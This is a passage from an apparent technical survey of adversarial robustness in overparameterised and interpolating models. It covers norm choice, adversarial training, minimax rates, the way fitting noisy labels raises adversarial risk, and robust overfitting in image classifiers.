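The bound depends on holding $\varepsilon$ fixed while the inputs grow longer. With 2,000 dimensions, a typical input has length 45, so $\varepsilon=0.4$ is less than 1% of its length. In 200,000 dimensions, the same percentage gives $\varepsilon=4$, which raises the interpolator's adversarial risk to about 6.8. At $d/n=2$, once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.25, no multiple of the interpolator does better than predicting zero. The few per cent that regularisation gains at $\varepsilon=0.4$ are therefore weak evidence of how much it helps against stronger attacks.

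### Attacks measured in the max norm

The projection argument also depends on measuring shifts by Euclidean length. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) compare adversaries that use different norms in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. Against a max-norm adversary, adversarial risk depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their Euclidean length, and a projection can increase that sum.

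With independent coordinates of equal variance and $d$ much larger than $n$, the interpolator has length $\sqrt{n/d}$, with its weight spread over all $d$ coordinates. Ribeiro and Schön conjecture, with support from simulations, that its absolute weights add up to about $0.8\sqrt n$, however large $d$ is. Suppose the true function is a single coordinate, so its absolute weights add up to 1. With 1,000 examples, the interpolator's sum is about 25. Changing each coordinate by 0.04 can then move the model's output by 1, the standard deviation of the labels, but moves the true function by only 0.04. So even an interpolator trained without label noise can be far more fragile than the true function under max-norm attacks.

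The units of the inputs matter as much as the norm. Dividing all inputs by a constant greater than 1 and multiplying the weights by it leaves every prediction unchanged, but an input shift of fixed size then changes the predictions more. Ribeiro and Schön tested this with 200 examples whose features were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables. As they added features, the standard risk and the Euclidean adversarial risk both fell. The max-norm adversarial risk grew steadily when they rescaled the inputs to a constant Euclidean length, but stayed roughly level when they held the largest coordinate constant.

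They conclude that the most extreme examples of fragility in high dimensions usually combine a max-norm attack with a budget set in proportion to Euclidean length, and they cite the model of Tsipras and colleagues as an example. This criticism applies more to their own regression version of that model than to the original. With 10,000 features, a shift of 0.1 in their version is about seven standard deviations of each feature. In the original classification problem, the shift of 0.06 is only 6% of a standard deviation.

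Ribeiro and Schön also show that adversarial training of a linear regression is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find its global minimum. The Euclidean version behaves much like ridge regression, and the max-norm version like the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights. In the problem with hidden variables, penalising the wrong norm gave little protection. The lasso and max-norm training stopped the max-norm risk from growing indefinitely, but ridge regression did not. Euclidean training either behaved like ridge regression or, with a large enough budget, set all weights to zero.

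### Classifiers that fit every attacked example

In regression, adversarial training with unrestricted shifts cannot reach zero loss, so the trained model does not interpolate. Restricting training to label-preserving shifts would require knowing the direction of $w^{\ast}$ in advance. A classifier needs only the right sign, however, and in high dimension it can classify every training example correctly under every permitted attack. Donhauser and colleagues therefore study classification separately. They label each point by the sign of its first coordinate and use max-norm attacks in both training and testing.

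Gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss then approaches the direction of the robust maximum-margin classifier. This is the shortest weight vector that satisfies

$$y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta)\ge1\quad\text{for every example } i \text{ and every permitted }\delta .$$

In simulations with $d/n=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this classifier had higher standard and adversarial risk than one trained with a suitable ridge penalty. Stopping gradient descent early gave a similar improvement. Donhauser and colleagues also derive the limits of both risks when $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, and these limits predict the same benefit from regularisation.

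Donhauser and colleagues tried training with only label-preserving shifts, because an unrestricted shift of 0.1 can push about 8% of inputs across the true boundary, which might introduce hidden label noise. The risks hardly changed, and the penalty still helped.

To produce this result, the penalty must improve the direction of the weights, since shrinking them all by the same factor leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that it does so by favouring sparse weights, which suit a true function that uses a single coordinate. A strongly penalised classifier roughly maximises the average margin over the training set, which it can do with few coordinates. The robust maximum-margin classifier must enlarge the smallest margin. Because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, raising every margin requires weight on many coordinates, and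 a max-norm adversary can exploit all of them. In their simulations, the ratio of the sum of absolute weights to the Euclidean length of the weight vector rose and fell with the adversarial risk.

Two further experiments support this account. With 8,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, flipping enough training labels made a perfect robust fit impossible, and the adversarial risk of the unpenalised classifier fell. A well-chosen penalty still did better, so Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding wrong labels. With Euclidean attacks, the penalty had almost no benefit. The account predicts this because a Euclidean adversary lowers every margin by the same multiple of $\|w\|$, which does not change the maximum-margin direction.

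This result is consistent with the near-optimal robust classifiers of Chen and colleagues because the settings differ. In their setting, the dimension grows faster than $n^2$ and the class means move apart as the dimension grows, whereas here $d/n$ is fixed and many inputs lie close to the true boundary.

Donhauser and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks with one hidden layer that distinguish handwritten ones from threes. To remove doubtful images, they first trained networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 units on the full training data and discarded every image that any of them took more than 100 passes to fit. They then trained on 2,000 of the remaining images. Accuracy under attack was clearly lower at the end of training than at its best point. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorems, since the best of many checkpoints cannot score below the last one, and images that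 are easy to fit may still be noisy. Deep networks show a similar decline during adversarial training, known as robust overfitting.

### Adversarial training with few examples

In all these cases the adversary exploits weights that the model should not have. Training against an adversary that weakens the true signal can raise risk instead of lowering it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, showed that adversarial training on finite data can raise the standard risk, even when the best predictor does well on both standard and adversarial risk. Their example is a convex problem, so poor optimisation cannot be the cause. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that adversarial training can also raise the adversarial risk.

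In their model, the first coordinate is $yr/2$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, and the other $d-1$ coordinates are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so that coordinate's sign always matches the label. The training budget $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is also below $r/2$ but may differ from the test budget $\varepsilon$.

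When $n<d-1$, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training examples, with some margin $g$ that is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The maximum-margin classifier combines the two sources of separation in proportion to the margin each one offers. Adversarial training reduces the margin of the first coordinate to $r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and leaves $g$ unchanged, so the classifier shifts weight from the signal to the noise. Its adversarial risk is

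$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon)}{\sigma g}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The risk rises with every increase in the training budget.

With $r=12$, $\sigma=1$, 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples, the settings of one of their simulations, $g$ is about 4.4. At a test budget of 4, ordinary training gives an adversarial risk of about 0.3%, and adversarial training with the same budget raises it to about 18%. Standard risk also rises, from practically zero to about 0.3%. Both classifiers fit all the training data, and every label is correct.

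Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs when the attack visibly obscured the object. They pasted water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and let the adversary darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training made a pretrained network less likely to change its answer under attack, but it increased errors on unaltered images by more. It raised the adversarial risk with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With 20 images and early stopping, the adversarial risk was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. When the attack masked a 2 by 2 pixel square in CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training again raised the adversarial risk on small training sets and lowered it on large ones. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the result on small sets worse.

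## Regression in fixed dimension: the cost of fitting every noisy point

Hao and Zhang's divergence result leaves open whether a more flexible method could fit noisy labels exactly and remain robust. In their 2026 paper on interpolation, Peng and Yang rule this out for regression in a fixed number of dimensions. Their bound covers every method that closely fits every noisy label, whatever its architecture or training procedure.

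### The best possible rate without interpolation

The inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Their density stays between two positive constants, so the training points fill the cube more densely as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed. Each label is the true value $f^{\ast}(x_i)$ plus independent noise $\xi_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$. The true function has smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$, this means $f^{\ast}$ changes by at most $L\|x-z\|^{\beta}$ between any two inputs $x$ and $z$. For larger $\beta$, $f^{\ast}$ has derivatives, and the highest-order ones satisfy a similar condition.

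A minimax rate is the speed at which the best possible method's risk falls on the hardest function in such a class. For standard risk it is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, proved that the rate for adversarial risk is, up to constant factors,

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

No method can avoid the first term, because the true function can change by about $\varepsilon^{\min(1,\beta)}$ within the adversary's reach. The attack affects the rate only when the first term exceeds the second. With $d=1$, $\beta=1$ and 1,000 examples, this happens once the budget exceeds about 0.1, ignoring constants. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, uses a stricter criterion, the largest error over all inputs.

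The method that reaches this rate divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial in each one to the nearby training points. The right cell width is proportional to the larger of $\varepsilon$ and $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, so the cells are wider under a strong attack than they would be for standard risk alone.

A small standard risk again does not guarantee a small adversarial risk, so the proof has to control the model's largest error within $\varepsilon$ of a typical input. In an example from the 2025 paper, the true function is zero on the unit interval and the model is wrong only at about $e^n$ equally spaced points. Its standard risk is zero, but an adversary who can move an input by $e^{-n}$ can always reach one of those points.

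### The largest noise value within reach

Now require the model to fit within a tolerance $\delta$ of every label, so that $|f(x_i)-y_i|\le\delta$ for all $i$. Exact interpolation is the case $\delta=0$. Without an adversary this requirement costs nothing, since some exact fits reach the standard minimax rate. With an adversary, Peng and Yang prove that the best rate becomes

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb E\Big[\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\Big]dx ,$$

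where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The new term is the square of the largest noise value within the adversary's reach, after subtracting the tolerance, averaged over test inputs.

No method that fits the labels can avoid this term. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. Each label is then pure noise, so the model's output at $x_i$ must have magnitude at least $|\xi_i|-\delta$. The adversary can move a test input $x$ to any training input within $\varepsilon$, including the one with the largest noise. Because the true function is constant, every shift preserves the true label, so restricting the adversary to label-preserving shifts would not remove the term.

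To show that the bound is attainable, Peng and Yang start from an estimator with the optimal adversarial rate and change its values only at the training inputs, moving each value to within $\delta$ of the corresponding label. The standard risk stays the same because a random test input never coincides with a training input. The modified estimator is discontinuous, but the same rate holds if the changes extend over very small neighbourhoods, so the fit can be made continuous or even smooth.

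### How the cost depends on δ and ε

The new term depends on the tolerance $\delta$ and on $n\varepsilon^d$, which is proportional to the average number of training points within distance $\varepsilon$ of a test point. If $\delta$ is at least a suitable multiple of $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, the term is negligible. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian noise values is typically about $3.4\sigma$, so a model with a tolerance of that order can ignore almost all the noise and hardly interpolates. If $\delta$ grows more slowly, like $(\log n)^t$ with $t<1/2$, and $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the adversarial risk falls more slowly than any power of $n$.

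The damage is greatest when $\delta$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, which includes exact fits.

| Training points within reach, on average | Size of the new term | Adversarial risk as data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than one | Proportional to $n\varepsilon^d$ | Can still fall to zero |
| About one | At least a positive constant | Stays above a positive level |
| More than a certain multiple of $\log n$ | Proportional to $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$ | Grows without limit |

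In the first row, $n\varepsilon^d$ is roughly the probability that the adversary can reach any training point. Even here, with $d=1$, $\beta=1$ and 1,000 examples, an exact fit loses the standard rate once the adversary's budget reaches about 0.00001, whereas a method that need not interpolate keeps it up to about 0.1.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit interval, the noise is Gaussian, the fit is exact and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The adversary can then search a window of width 0.02. The last column below gives the expected value of the largest squared noise when the window contains exactly the number of points in the second column.

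| Training examples | Points within reach | Expected largest squared noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | $1.6\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 20 | $4.9\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | 200 | $8.9\sigma^2$ |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | $13\sigma^2$ |

More data increase the exact fit's adversarial risk, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The risk grows much more slowly than in minimum-norm linear regression, where quadrupling the data could quadruple it. But because the true function is bounded, with enough data the exact fit has a higher adversarial risk than a model that always predicts zero.

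The logarithm comes from the tails of the Gaussian distribution. If the noise were bounded, the new term could not exceed the square of the largest possible noise value, so the risk would level off instead of growing. Without noise the term disappears, as it does in the linear case.

The growth also depends on fitting the few labels with the largest errors. For this reason, Peng and Yang's corollary about neural networks assumes that the total squared training error is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$. This is far stricter than assuming a small average error, and a network that misses a few outlying labels can violate it.

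The effect weakens in higher dimensions because the same number of points leaves more empty space. With 1,000 examples and a max-norm budget of 0.01, the adversary can reach an average of 20 training points in one dimension, 0.4 in two and 0.008 in three. If 50,000 images with 3,072 values each were spread evenly over the cube, the expected number within 8/255 of a given input would be below $10^{-3000}$. Real photographs are not spread evenly, so they violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is informative for problems with a few input variables and dense data, but it does not explain why image networks are fragile.

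### Simulations and fuel-consumption data

Peng and Yang tested the theory on three smooth functions of one variable, with inputs uniform on $[-2,2]$ and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives median risks over 100 repetitions for the function $x^3-x$ with 80 training examples. The local polynomial fit averages out the noise. The singular-kernel fit is also a local polynomial, but a training point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches that point, so the curve passes through every label. The minimum-norm network has one hidden layer and the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

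| Fit | Tolerance δ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | None | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, altered at the training inputs | About 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, altered at the training inputs | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

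The first three fits have the same standard risk, but the adversarial risk triples as the tolerance shrinks. The singular-kernel fit shows the gap most clearly, since its standard risk is close to that of the best fits but its adversarial risk is about nine times higher. The nearest-neighbour fit and the network do badly even without an attack. The network's results also varied greatly, with standard errors nearly as large as the medians.

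The noise term predicts the singular-kernel results well. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, about 2 of the 80 training points lie within reach, and the expected largest squared noise is 1.6 times 0.5, or about 0.8. For the function $x+\cos 3x$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples raises the number of points within reach from 4 to 15 and the predicted term from about 1.2 to 2.2. The measured adversarial risk of the singular-kernel fit rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while that of the ordinary local polynomial fit fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

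Their real-data test used 392 cars, with fuel consumption in miles per gallon as the label. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars, tested it on the other 92, and repeated this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median standard error rose from 0.595 after 30 passes through the data, its lowest point, to 0.681 after 1,000. The error under attack rose from 1.313 to 3.042 and was lowest after 20 passes. With all the predictors, both errors were lower and the extra damage under attack was smaller, as the theory predicts for a higher dimension.

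This test is weaker evidence than the simulations. The true function for the car data is unknown, so Peng and Yang measured errors against the noisy labels. The attack could also shift each variable by up to a tenth of its full range. A car that much heavier would use more fuel, so part of the measured error comes from shifts that change the correct answer. That part cannot easily explain why the error rose during training, though, because the attack stayed the same.

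### When a wide network should stop training

In the cars experiment, the damage under attack grew as training continued. Hou and colleagues analyse this effect for very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel as Hao and Zhang did. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and $k(x)$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and those inputs. A network that starts at zero and trains on the squared error for a time $t$ then predicts

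$$f_t(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-tK/n}\big)\,y .$$

The label vector $y$ is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of $K$. By time $t$, the network has fitted a share $1-e^{-t\lambda/n}$ of a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them early. Independent noise also contains jagged patterns with small eigenvalues, which take much longer to fit. Stopping early leaves these out, much as a ridge penalty of about $1/t$ would. But *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) cites comparisons in which the best stopping time and the best penalty lead to different risks.

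Hou and colleagues measure smoothness by a Sobolev index $s$, roughly the number of derivatives with a finite average square. The minimax adversarial rate is the same as before, with $s$ in place of $\beta$. They prove that when $s>d/2$, a sufficiently wide network reaches this rate if training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. At that point the network's norm is still bounded on average, which limits how much its output can change within distance $\varepsilon$.

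The network reaches this rate by training only on unaltered inputs, and the stopping time does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so training does not require knowing the strength of the attack. This is not always possible for rougher functions. When $s\le d/2$, the true function can have an infinitely high peak. As the data grow, any accurate estimate must take ever larger values near the peak, and an adversary with a fixed budget can move nearby inputs there. Hou and colleagues use such a function to prove that no single estimator can reach the optimal rate at every budget.

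If training never stops, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. The interpolator's adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, even if the budget $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the data grow, provided that $n\varepsilon^d$ still grows without limit. The proof compares the highest and lowest noise values among the training points within reach of an allowed perturbation. The interpolator fits both labels exactly, so its output changes by at least the difference between the two noise values, minus twice the bound on the true function. The result holds for every bounded true function, whereas Peng and Yang's rate describes the hardest function in a class.

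The same lower bound holds at every finite time beyond $n^{1+6/d}$. With $d=1$, $s=1$ and 1,000 examples, the recommended stopping time is about 100, ignoring constants, while the lower bound starts at $10^{21}$. This threshold is very conservative. The smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs, which is typically about $n^{-2}$ in one dimension, so the network should have fitted nearly everything by a time of order $n^3$, or $10^9$ here. The theorem does not establish when between 100 and $10^9$ the damage becomes serious.

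Hou and colleagues computed the kernel predictions for a sine wave in one dimension, a sine of the average of five inputs, and the progression of diabetes based on ten variables from medical records. In all three cases, adversarial risk fell to a minimum during training and then rose again, at budgets of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In one dimension the risk rose steeply at the end, while in the other two cases it levelled off at a high value. An actual network with 100,000 hidden units and 10 training points also had a U-shaped risk curve. Its early fit was smooth, and its final fit had sharp peaks at the noisy points.

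They also tried to repair the final fit by smoothing, which replaces each prediction with a trimmed average of the predictions for randomly shifted copies of the input. Smoothing kept the risk stable in one dimension, even after a million steps, but worked poorly on the five-dimensional problem and the diabetes data.

The guarantee for early stopping depends on the kernel approximation. In practice, networks of ordinary width learn new features of the data as their weights move substantially, and Hou and colleagues leave that case open. Peng and Yang's lower bound for interpolation does not depend on the approximation, since it applies to any network that fits all the labels closely enough.

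### Spikes too narrow for a random input to hit

The U-shaped curves at $\varepsilon=0$ show that overfitting also raised the standard risk, so these experiments do not separate the two risks. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved that this increase is typical of common kernels in fixed dimension. For a range of kernels, the standard risk stays above a positive multiple of $\sigma^2$ however large $n$ becomes, provided that the fit's training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's. This happens because each memorised noise value distorts the fit over a region of volume about $1/n$. A constant share of the $n$ training points cause such distortions, so together they affect a constant share of the cube. Related theorems in the paper cover wide networks with ReLU units,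 which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise.

To make overfitting benign, Haas and colleagues make these regions much smaller. They add a very narrow kernel $\check k$ of height $\rho$ to an ordinary smooth kernel $\tilde k$:

$$k(x,z)=\tilde k(x,z)+\rho\,\check k(x,z).$$

The narrow kernel equals 1 when $x=z$ and is almost zero at the distance between neighbouring training points. Its matrix of values on the training inputs is therefore close to the identity, and the minimum-norm interpolator becomes approximately

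$$f(x)=\tilde k(x)^{\top}(\tilde K+\rho I)^{-1}y+\rho\,\check k(x)^{\top}(\tilde K+\rho I)^{-1}y ,$$

where $\tilde K$ is the matrix for the smooth kernel, and $\tilde k(x)$ and $\check k(x)$ are the vectors of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The first part is exactly the prediction of kernel ridge regression with penalty $\rho$. The second part is nearly zero away from the training points. At training point $i$ it equals the difference between the label and the ridge prediction, so it adds a spike of just the right height to fit the label. If $\rho$ and the spike width shrink at suitable speeds, the standard risk tends to zero. With the best choice of $\rho$, its rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors for sufficiently smooth true functions.

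Hou and colleagues apply this idea to the neural tangent kernel, with spikes of width $n^{-3/d}$. With 1,000 examples in one dimension, the width is $10^{-9}$, so all the spikes together cover only a few millionths of the unit interval. A random test input almost never lands on a spike, but an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can move it onto any of about 20 spikes. Hou and colleagues prove that after long training the adversarial risk again grows at least like $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$. For smooth true functions that vanish near the edge of the cube, the standard risk of the final interpolator tends to zero. Overfitting can therefore be benign in a fixed number of dimensions while the adversarial risk diverges, and the true function need not be linear.

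A network can produce similar spikes if its activation function is changed slightly. Haas and colleagues added a high-frequency sine wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 to the ReLU function. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the altered one fitted every label and had nearly optimal standard risk.

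After training, Haas and colleagues could separate the spikes from the smooth part of the altered network by removing the sine waves from its units. The smooth part alone does not fit the noisy labels. Although a different activation function can restore the optimal standard risk, Peng and Yang's bound implies that no architecture can both fit every noisy label closely and achieve the optimal adversarial rate once the budget is large enough for the noise term to dominate.

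### Networks that fit every attacked training point

Adversarial training reaches zero loss only if the model matches each label after every permitted shift of its input. Unlike a linear regression, a large network can do this if the regions around different training inputs do not overlap. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some zero-loss networks also predict well. The proof covers max-norm attacks and allows noisy labels.

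Their construction starts with a network that predicts well on fresh inputs. Around each training input they place a small cube of half-width $\varepsilon$, on which the output equals the noisy label, with a steep ramp at the edge. The cubes stay apart because $\varepsilon$ must be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between two training inputs. The standard risk reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor if $\varepsilon$ is also below

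$$n^{-\frac{4\beta+d}{d(2\beta+d)}} ,$$

which is the budget at which Peng and Yang's exact fits lose the standard rate. A network with on the order of $n\log n$ parameters is large enough.

Noise still raises the adversarial risk of these networks. A random test input gets a wrong value only if it lies in one of the $n$ cubes, which have a total volume of $n(2\varepsilon)^d$. An adversary can also move an input into a cube from up to $\varepsilon$ outside it, which increases the total volume of vulnerable inputs to $n(4\varepsilon)^d$. Shi and colleagues prove that the excess adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2n(4\varepsilon)^d$, minus a term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for the variation of the true function. For moderately small budgets, their best networks match this order. Peng and Yang's noise term also has this order when the adversary can rarely reach a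 training point. They find the same difference between $2\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$ in classification with noisy labels.

The condition on $\varepsilon$ is very restrictive in low dimensions. Among 1,000 random points on the unit interval, the closest two are typically about $10^{-6}$ apart, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $2\times10^{-7}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the regions around neighbouring points overlap and their noisy labels conflict, so no model can have zero loss. Shi and colleagues argue that the condition is mild for images, because the upper limit on half the smallest distance, $n^{-1/d}$, is close to 1 when $d=3{,}072$. But the smallest distance in a real collection can be much shorter than this limit allows.

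The theorems also show only that such networks exist, and Shi and colleagues leave open how a training algorithm could find them. The construction behind their bounds on adversarial risk starts from a network that already approximates the true function, but a learner with only noisy labels does not have that function.

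## Image classifiers trained until they fit every label

Peng and Yang's bound for regression relies on an attack that moves an input onto a training point with a noisy label, and the same attack can work against classifiers. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin and colleagues considered classifiers that fit every training label while their standard risk tends to the optimum. They assumed that inputs can fall anywhere in a bounded region and that any label can be wrong. As the training set grows, the probability that such a classifier disagrees with the best possible one on a random input tends to zero. But for any fixed distance, every point in the region eventually has an input within that distance on which the two disagree.

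The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls. With enough data, every ball contains a training example with a wrong label, and the classifier repeats that label. How much of the surrounding space is also misclassified depends on the method. Suppose a simplex, the $d$-dimensional version of a triangle, has one mislabelled corner and $d$ correct ones. Nearest-neighbour classification misclassifies about $1/d$ of the simplex, but linear interpolation between the corners misclassifies only $1/2^d$. In 20 dimensions, that is 5% compared with one part in a million. Even with linear interpolation, an adversary can still move inputs to the mislabelled corner.

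The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension, so if the inputs fill a space of thousands of dimensions, the argument applies only with an impossibly large amount of data. It is more useful when the inputs form clusters.

### How a few wrong labels can spoil a whole cluster

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version for clustered data. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\rho$ together hold at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs. Each ball holds at least $c_2/N$ and contains a single class. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. If

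$$n\ \ge\ \frac{N}{\eta c_2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\kappa},$$

then with probability at least $1-\kappa$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ at budget $\varepsilon=2\rho$.

A training example falls in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/N$. The chance that none of the $n$ examples is a mislabelled one in that ball is at most $e^{-n\eta c_2/N}$, which is at most $\kappa/N$. Summing over the $N$ balls gives at most $\kappa$, so with probability at least $1-\kappa$ every ball contains a mislabelled example. Any test input in a ball is within $2\rho$ of that example, which the classifier gets wrong because it fits the wrong label.

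Suppose there are 100 clusters with 1% of the inputs each, and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training examples, there is a 99% probability that the adversary can fool any classifier that fits every training label, on every input. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 9,200 examples are enough. The standard risk can be zero in both cases, because a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training inputs meets the theorem's conditions.

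Real image collections do not meet the theorem's conditions at the usual budgets. According to figures in Shi's talk *Can we avoid robust overfitting in adversarial training?*, test and training images with different labels in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.22 apart in the max norm, about seven times the usual budget of 8/255. For handwritten digits the distance is 0.81, against a listed budget of 0.1. An attack within these budgets can't move a test image onto a training image with a different label. So if memorised labels make image networks fragile, the networks must spread each wrong label well beyond the mislabelled image. Sanyal and colleagues accept that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens their theorem and gives an example in which the learner's inductive bias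 greatly increases the harm from wrong labels.

### Experiments with added label noise

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem. They generated 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one image of a zero and one of a one. They then flipped a share of the labels and trained a four-layer network. The attack could change each pixel by up to 64/255. The variance of the noise determined whether the network could tell the examples apart well enough to memorise their labels. The table shows the results as the share of wrong labels grew.

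| Noise variance | Training error | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | High, because the network cannot memorise the wrong labels | Low | Low |
| 0.3 | Falls below the share of wrong labels once memorisation begins | Very low | Rises rapidly |
| 0.5 | Zero | Rises | Rises faster |

The middle row shows the gap most clearly, since memorisation hardly affects performance on ordinary inputs but makes attacks much more successful. At 0.1, the network does not fit the wrong labels in the data, and it remains robust.

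Most successful attacks moved an input close to mislabelled training examples of the other class in the features that the network computes just before its final decision, as the theorem predicts. The network fitted the correct labels first. After 20 training steps it already separated the classes well, and attacks succeeded far less often than after 160 steps, when it had also fitted the wrong labels.

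The same pattern appeared on the full set of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As a larger share of the training images received random labels, adversarial risk rose sharply and standard risk much more slowly, in a small convolutional network for the digits and in three standard architectures for CIFAR-10. Label noise from real annotators may be less harmful, since *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* found that it damaged robustness less than uniformly random labels did. Overfitting can also raise standard risk. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a residual network, a common type of image classifier, overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

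MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 both contain some wrong labels. Ordinary networks fit the ones that Sanyal and colleagues identified, but networks trained adversarially or with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances standard against adversarial error, did not. Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST digits. The ordinary network fit every label, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which were mislabelled.

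The paper's results support a weaker claim than its conclusion that robust training ignores label noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so giving 15% of them random labels would produce about 8,100 wrong labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted nearly nine-tenths of the wrong labels.

Adversarial training also misfits unusual images with correct labels, such as a rare kind of dog. A network cannot easily distinguish a rare dog from a cat labelled "dog". Sanyal and colleagues argue that misfitting these unusual images lowers standard accuracy, because the test set contains similar ones.

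### Representations that leave no room for a robust boundary

Removing wrong labels does not make networks robust, so Sanyal and colleagues conjecture another cause, which is that networks often learn poor representations (the features on which the final decision depends). They prove that for some problems with noisy labels, one representation allows high standard accuracy and high robustness but cannot fit the noise, while another allows a perfect fit and high standard accuracy but little robustness.

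A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true label is "yes" for every number above zero, and a few training labels are wrong. A rule with a single threshold cannot fit the wrong labels, but it is accurate and robust except near zero. A rule with any number of intervals can fit the wrong labels by placing a tiny interval around each one. This second rule is almost as accurate, but an adversary can move nearby inputs into those intervals.

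Coarse labels may also lead to poor representations. A network that only has to separate broad classes can do so with a few features that are easy to disturb, even when the images contain better ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that training on finer labels, which divide each class into subclasses, produced more robust networks. This supports the conjecture but does not isolate the cause, since finer labels also give the network more information about each image.

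### Adversarial risk that rises during adversarial training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied what happens when adversarial training continues for a long time. They used projected gradient descent, an attack that starts with a small random change to the image and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the change back within the permitted range whenever a step exceeds it. The error under this attack is a lower estimate of the true adversarial risk, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

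In ordinary training, the test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so practitioners train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, the error on attacked test images reached a minimum and then rose, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Best" gives the rates at the point in training with the lowest error under attack, and "final" gives the average over the last five epochs.

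| Data | Budget | Adversarial risk, best | Adversarial risk, final | Standard risk, best | Standard risk, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8/255, max norm | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| House numbers | 128/255, Euclidean | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
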